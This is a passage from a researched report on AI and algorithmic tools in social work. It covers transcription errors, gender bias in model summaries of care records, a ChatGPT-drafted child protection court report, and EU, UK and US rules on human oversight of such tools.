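| 5–145 days | 0.60 | 53% | 58% |
| 146–232 days | 0.55 | 56% | 63% |
| 233–387 days | 0.40 | 61% | 70% |
| 388–840 days | 0.47 | 45% | 60% |

The model was least reliable in the long cases that the agency most wanted to understand. In the longest ones, a manager relying on it would have thought that most notes concerned the plan, when fewer than half did. These families had often run into problems that the plan didn't cover. In the researchers' example, a plan asks a parent to work on communication with a child, but the parent is then put under house arrest and can't visit. A progress tracker that counts too many notes as relevant could hide the need to replace such a plan.

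The model missed that a hospital's acronym referred to mental health treatment, and it mixed people up because the researchers had removed their names. A larger model with access to the names would probably do better on both. Other cases were hard for people to judge too. One plan said that the agency would help separated parents work with a mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between them herself. The agency staff on the research team saw reasons both for and against counting her notes as relevant. No caseworker used the model's labels during the study, so it doesn't show whether the labels would change anyone's decisions.

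### Time saved in British social work

*What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that British social workers spend at least 68 percent of their time on text, or about 25 hours of a 37-hour week. In *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education* (Rothera and Macdonald, 2025), one health service social worker reports that AI cut the time spent documenting case notes by 30 to 50 percent. A 30 percent saving on all text work would free seven and a half hours a week for each social worker. The real saving must be smaller, because transcription tools help with only some of this work.

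Rothera and Macdonald collected evidence for Social Work England in March 2025 through a survey, interviews and focus groups with people who had volunteered to take part. Of the social workers who responded, 40 percent had used AI at their employer's direction. While 83 percent of participants agreed that AI can help reduce the administrative burden, only 48 percent agreed that it can support better-informed decisions. Some social workers with dyslexia or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder described the tools as transformative. A child told one dyslexic social worker that a visit had gone better because the worker "really looked at me".

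These are opinions and personal accounts, not measurements. Rothera and Macdonald write that many of the claims about time savings have not been tested outside small local evaluations. Published research offers little help, since 95 percent of the peer-reviewed articles Haider and colleagues reviewed came from health disciplines. Even an accurate measure of the time saved would not show how that time is used. Global Government Forum's *Transcribing trust* raises the possibility that employers will give staff more cases.

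How much time a tool saves also depends on how carefully workers check its drafts. Suppose a social worker needs 60 minutes to write up a one-hour visit herself. With a tool, she spends 10 minutes reading and correcting the draft, which saves 50 minutes. If she also listens to the whole recording, she spends 70 minutes, 10 more than without the tool. An agency that reports large time savings may have an accurate tool, or staff who check very little.

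A practice leader told Rothera and Macdonald that supervisors were approving AI-assisted reports with fewer revisions. The reports may have improved, as the leader believed, but fluent prose may also have made supervisors less critical. The number of corrections therefore wouldn't show whether the notes are accurate. An agency could check by comparing a random sample of signed notes with the recordings and counting missing facts as well as false ones.

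### Errors in the official record

In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published the best-known study of these tools so far. Writing for the institute, Parker (2026) argues in *Scribe and prejudice* that transcription could give social workers considerably more time with people, but that outputs could have serious consequences if nobody reviews them properly. The institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025 (CASCAIDr, 2026). It found the tools in use at 85 local authorities (CARE, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

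The errors can be serious. CARE mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. A later reader might act on such a warning or use it as evidence about whether a parent can cope. Interviews can show that such errors occur, but not how often or how many a worker removes before signing.

The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports that social workers in the study accepted full responsibility for what the tools produce, but had very different ideas of how reliable the tools are and what human review involves. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* warns that they could face professional or legal consequences for mistakes in the notes. This gives them a reason to check carefully but no extra time to do so. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* quotes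 the institute's judgement that current approaches to ethics and evaluation are "limited and light-touch".

### Two summaries of the same person

An omission is especially hard to notice if it follows a pattern across many records. The London School of Economics study *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) looked for such a pattern in records of 617 older people who needed care in London. Rickman made two versions of each record, identical except for the person's gender, and had four language models summarise both. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 dated from 2024, and the other two models from 2019.

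Llama 3 treated men and women alike. Gemma used about 5 percent more words about physical health and 8 percent more about mental health when the record described a man. It also used blunter words for men:

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Unable | 373 | 276 |
| Complex | 167 | 105 |
| Disabled | 18 | 1 |

In one pair of summaries, the man had been in hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "health complications". Gemma mostly left out or softened facts about women and rarely invented any about men. When Rickman searched the 29,616 summaries for 54 medical terms, he found only 18 cases in which a model had added a diagnosis not in the record.

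A social worker who checked the woman's summary for false statements would have found none, because the woman did have health complications. The social worker would also never see the summary Gemma would have written about a man with the same illnesses. Only someone who compares many such pairs of summaries, as Rickman did, can find this kind of bias.

Rickman compared the wording of summaries and did not measure the care people received. He argues that a manager who reads that a man has a complex medical history may act faster or give him more help than a woman with the same needs, and that a later visit in person might not fully correct this. That is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by giving care managers the male or female summary at random and asking how many hours of help they would approve. The records in the study were also short, at 200 to 500 words, and LSE's *AI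 tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* says it is unclear which models councils use. Because two models from the same year gave such different results, a council can't judge its own tool by the average across models.

### A doll in a court report

In Victoria, Australia, a caseworker used ChatGPT to help write a report for a children's court, and neither she nor her manager caught an error in it before it reached the court. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the state's privacy regulator, OVIC, describes the case. The child protection department had removed a young child from parents who were facing charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. The report, which was meant to help the court decide whether the child needed protection, stated that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. It later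 listed the doll among the parents' strengths, because they had provided "age-appropriate toys".

The caseworker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the writing more professional, and claimed to check and edit what it produced. The team manager reviewed and signed the report. About a week after the department submitted it, one of its lawyers read the report before another hearing and noticed the unusual language and the poor assessment of risk. The department withdrew and replaced the report. OVIC found that the errors had not changed the department's or the court's decisions.

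This error was easier to find than most because the document contained two contradictory statements about the doll. If the draft had mentioned only the toys, the manager would have needed to know the file to see the problem. Unusual language, including American spellings and oddly elaborate sentences, alerted the lawyer, but it is also an unreliable warning. The department reported the incident in December 2023, and newer models can write in an agency's usual style.

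We can't tell from one case how often reviewers miss such errors. The department looked through a year of cases from the caseworker's wider unit and found 100 with signs that somebody might have used ChatGPT. It couldn't confirm this because it couldn't see what staff had typed. Between July and December 2023, nearly 900 of its employees, almost 13 percent of the workforce, visited the ChatGPT website.

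OVIC ordered the department to stop child protection staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools, and to block the tools on its systems until 5 November 2026. Blocking them there doesn't prevent caseworkers from using them on their own phones. In Rothera and Macdonald's survey in England, 37 of 155 social workers said they had used generative AI without direction from their employer. The true number may be higher, because focus groups suggested that social workers are reluctant to admit it. If a manager doesn't know that a model wrote a draft, they have no particular reason to check it for things the model left out.

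## What do laws require of the human review?

European Union law restricts decisions that software makes alone, so an agency there may be acting unlawfully if its caseworkers merely sign off on a tool's output. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of tools that help decide who gets benefits or social housing, though it may not cover child protection scores. Neither law specifies how many of a tool's mistakes a reviewer has to catch. The United States has no general law of either kind.

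### When does a score count as the decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them and protects the person's rights. A social services agency would usually need to rely on such a law.

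In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve every result. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that its customers made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

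The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. SCHUFA had told the woman her score but, citing trade secrecy, refused to reveal the factors and weights behind it. If the court had ruled that only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to give her this information, and the lender would generally not have known enough to provide it.

An agency that buys scores from an outside company is in a similar position to the lender in the CJEU case. If an agency calculates the scores itself, a court would probably look more closely at what the caseworker contributed. The CJEU relied on how often banks followed low scores, but it did not set a percentage of agreement above which a score becomes the decision. Frequent agreement would be weaker evidence that a score decided a social work case, because caseworkers may agree with a tool for their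 own reasons.

Among the tools described earlier, Poland's job centre profiles come closest to the SCHUFA case, because counsellors rarely changed them and the law tied help to the profile. If EU law applied to the two American tools, Allegheny County's would be harder to classify, because staff often overrode the early high-risk default and a high score was therefore far from decisive. New York City's ranking largely determines by itself which investigations get an extra review, so the dispute would be about whether that review significantly affects a family.

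Article 22 is stricter for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, which many social services files contain. Even when a law authorizes a fully automated decision, an agency may use such data in it only for reasons of substantial public interest or with the person's explicit consent. The GDPR's preamble, which guides courts but doesn't bind them, adds that automated decisions of this kind should not be made about children.

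### Which tools does the AI Act cover?

The AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists in an annex, Annex III. The list includes tools that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) apply this to specific examples:

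| Tool | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk |
| Ranks applicants for social housing | High-risk |
| Flags benefit claims for a human to check for fraud | High-risk |
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim | High-risk |
| Summarises medical reports that the case handler must also review | Exempt |
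| Transcribes and summarises a conversation with an applicant | Exempt if the case handler was present and can check the summary |
| Uses anonymised data to match people with support services and fill in applications | Not covered |

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement does not affect a tool's classification under the draft, but is one of the requirements for high-risk tools. By contrast, genuine human involvement can put a decision outside the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR.

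The draft's exemption for summaries of conversations is lenient. It requires only that the case handler be able to check the summary, not that they do so, and omissions are hard to spot.

Another reason simple scoring systems may fall outside the Act is that it covers only AI systems, and its preamble excludes software that merely carries out rules defined by people. Poland's ministry chose the points and cut-offs for its profiles itself, so the Act might set no requirements for a similar tool, while it would set many for a statistical model with better evidence behind it.

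### Are child protection scores high-risk?

Neither Annex III nor the Commission's examples for public assistance mention child protection. The draft guidelines define essential services as those that people apply for or receive and need in order to participate fully in society or improve their standard of living. Parents do not apply for an investigation, and it does not raise their standard of living, so a score that only helps a hotline decide whether to investigate is probably outside this category. If the agency also used the score to decide which families get childcare or other support, the tool would probably fall within it.

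Annex III also covers tools that assess a person's risk of becoming the victim of a crime, but only if law enforcement authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use them. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a web page of examples, includes police tools that predict domestic violence, partly from social services records. A police force that scored children's risk of abuse would probably fall under this entry. A child protection agency usually would not, because its job is to protect children, not prosecute offenders, although this could depend on its powers under national law. A score that a family court used to help establish the facts might fall under a separate entry on the administration of justice.

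AEQUITAS, a project on fairness in AI, assessed a tool to help hospitals identify neglected children. Participants thought the tool did not directly affect people in the areas that Annex III covers. This is weak support for the view that Annex III excludes child protection, because they were assessing whether the tool broke the Act's ban on social scoring, not whether it was high-risk.

On this reading, an agency would have more duties when software recommends a housing benefit than when it recommends sending an investigator to a family's home. The GDPR would still apply to both. The Commission could clarify this in its final guidelines, or use its power to amend Annex III.

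### What must the overseer be able to do?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the company that provides a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The agency that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

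Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that, to their knowledge, this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They object that the duty falls on the provider, although individual and organisational factors at the agency using the tool also cause the bias. A software company can display a warning, but it can't give a counsellor more than five minutes for an interview. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving overreliance often requires knowing what the right decision was. Auditors can establish that when the decision follows from a food assistance rule, but rarely when it depends on a forecast about a child.

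Awareness alone does not ensure good review. Polish counsellors who were critical of their tool still hesitated to correct it openly. The benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles could not tell good suggestions from bad ones, so a general warning might have led them to reject more of both. Article 14 doesn't mention the danger of ignoring good advice.

### The postponed dates

These duties were due to apply to the tools in Annex III from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The new dates won't move automatically if the standards are late again.

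Public authorities get more time to meet the EU AI Act's high-risk duties for tools that are already in use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives their deadline as August 2030. An agency that introduces a benefits tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before those duties apply, unless the tool's design changes significantly. Article 22 of the GDPR applies throughout this period.

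### Britain and the United States

Britain has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. When judging whether involvement was meaningful, the organisation must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Solely automated decisions are now generally lawful, even when they affect people significantly, if the organisation tells those people about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, as social care decisions often do. The government can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement.

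No federal statute in the United States gives people a general right to human review when a state or county agency uses an algorithm. The Children's Bureau requires only the recipients of its 2026 grants to let staff override their models. The constitutional right to due process partly protects people who receive benefits. In K.W. v. Armstrong (2016), a federal court in Idaho ruled that the state had violated this right by using an unreliable formula to set budgets for disability care. Since 2022, New York City has required its agencies to report each year which algorithmic tools they use. The public reports describe how the city's child protection ranking works.

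### Can families find out the score?

American families often can't find out whether they have been flagged or how they were scored. New York's agency doesn't tell families about its flags, and the Associated Press reported in 2022 that families in Allegheny County were not allowed to know their scores. Trail thinks scores may eventually reach the courtroom, if only because one side obtains them as evidence, but a lawyer is unlikely to ask for a score without knowing it exists.

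Disclosing the score and the records behind it could help a family correct a mistake, such as a record that belongs to somebody else. It could also hurt the family, because high scores moved lawyers and judges towards removal in Trail's experiment. One solution would be to give both to the family's lawyer but keep them from the judge unless the family chooses to rely on them.

In the EU, people can generally ask for the personal data that an agency holds about them, which should include a score. Under the GDPR, their right to an explanation of the logic behind the score depends on whether the decision counts as automated. A family can therefore have less right to an explanation if the caseworker reviews the score carefully than if the caseworker accepts every score. The AI Act partly fills this gap by letting people ask the agency, for most tools in Annex III, to explain what role the system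 played in a decision that significantly affects them.

### Does required oversight protect flawed tools?

Ben Green doubts that such rules protect people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people often cannot do the oversight the policies assign them. He added that the promise of oversight makes flawed tools seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame for errors to frontline staff. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting a tool, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

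The field evidence only partly supports his claim about people's abilities. Wrong suggestions misled most benefits caseworkers even on easy questions, which fits the claim well. Allegheny's screeners, who could check the records, caught many scores that were too low but fewer that were too high. Larimer County's teams seem to have chosen better with the score, but their model was working normally, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have caught a faulty one.

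These differences suggest that oversight depends heavily on working conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research to list four conditions. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job well. In the study's workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. A rule that a person must approve every case can create the same kind of work.

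Green's claim that oversight makes flawed tools acceptable is harder to test, because nobody knows which tools agencies would have rejected without it. Officials do use the argument. For example, the head of the federal agency behind the 2026 grants called the projects decision support. But Illinois and Oregon abandoned their tools even though workers made the decisions. The promise of human review probably makes a tool easier to introduce, but it doesn't guarantee that agencies will keep using the tool if it performs poorly or policy changes.

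His proposal is difficult in practice because an agency can't have field evidence about a new tool before anyone uses it. The agency could first test the tool on old cases whose outcomes are known, then run a small randomised trial and expand only if the results are good. This would take longer than writing a policy that gives caseworkers the final say, but such a policy provides no evidence that they can use that power well.

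### What would an agency have to record?

A signature and a low override rate are not enough to show that a review is real. Suppose that a tool recommends refusing 200 benefit claims in each of two offices. Caseworkers write down a provisional decision before they see the recommendation and a final one afterwards:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused provisionally | 120 | 186 |
| Refused finally | 190 | 190 |
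| Final agreement with the tool | 95% | 95% |
| Net shift towards refusal | 70 | 4 |

The agreement rates are identical, but only Office A's caseworkers rely heavily on the tool. That may be good if the tool's recommendations reflected rules the caseworkers had missed. To find out, specialists who haven't seen the recommendations could review a random sample of the claims on which caseworkers changed their minds.

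Caseworkers might put less effort into a provisional decision if they know a recommendation is coming. The agency could check this by hiding the recommendation for a random share of claims and comparing the final decisions. In child protection, it would need to follow closed cases as well as investigated ones, using hospital records where the law allows.

The agency should also record whether reviewers have what they need to disagree with the tool:

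| Condition | Useful record |
|---|---|
| Power | How many overrides supervisors approved or reversed, and why |
| Knowledge | What the tool displayed, which files the reviewer opened, and how many planted errors they found in training |
| Control | The time available for each case and the number of cases per day |
| Motivation | Any bonuses, warnings or extra work that follow from agreeing or disagreeing |

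The AI Act requires agencies to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. That may be enough when someone quickly appeals a benefits decision, but the Colorado and Allegheny models predict whether a child will be removed from home within two years. An agency that deleted its logs after six months could not check whether its caseworkers were right to depart from a model's score.

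Keeping detailed records also takes time, and Allegheny's staff already found it tedious to justify each override. An agency could ask the extra questions in only one in 20 cases, chosen at random, and ask them regardless of whether the caseworker agrees with the tool, so that agreeing is no longer the easier choice.
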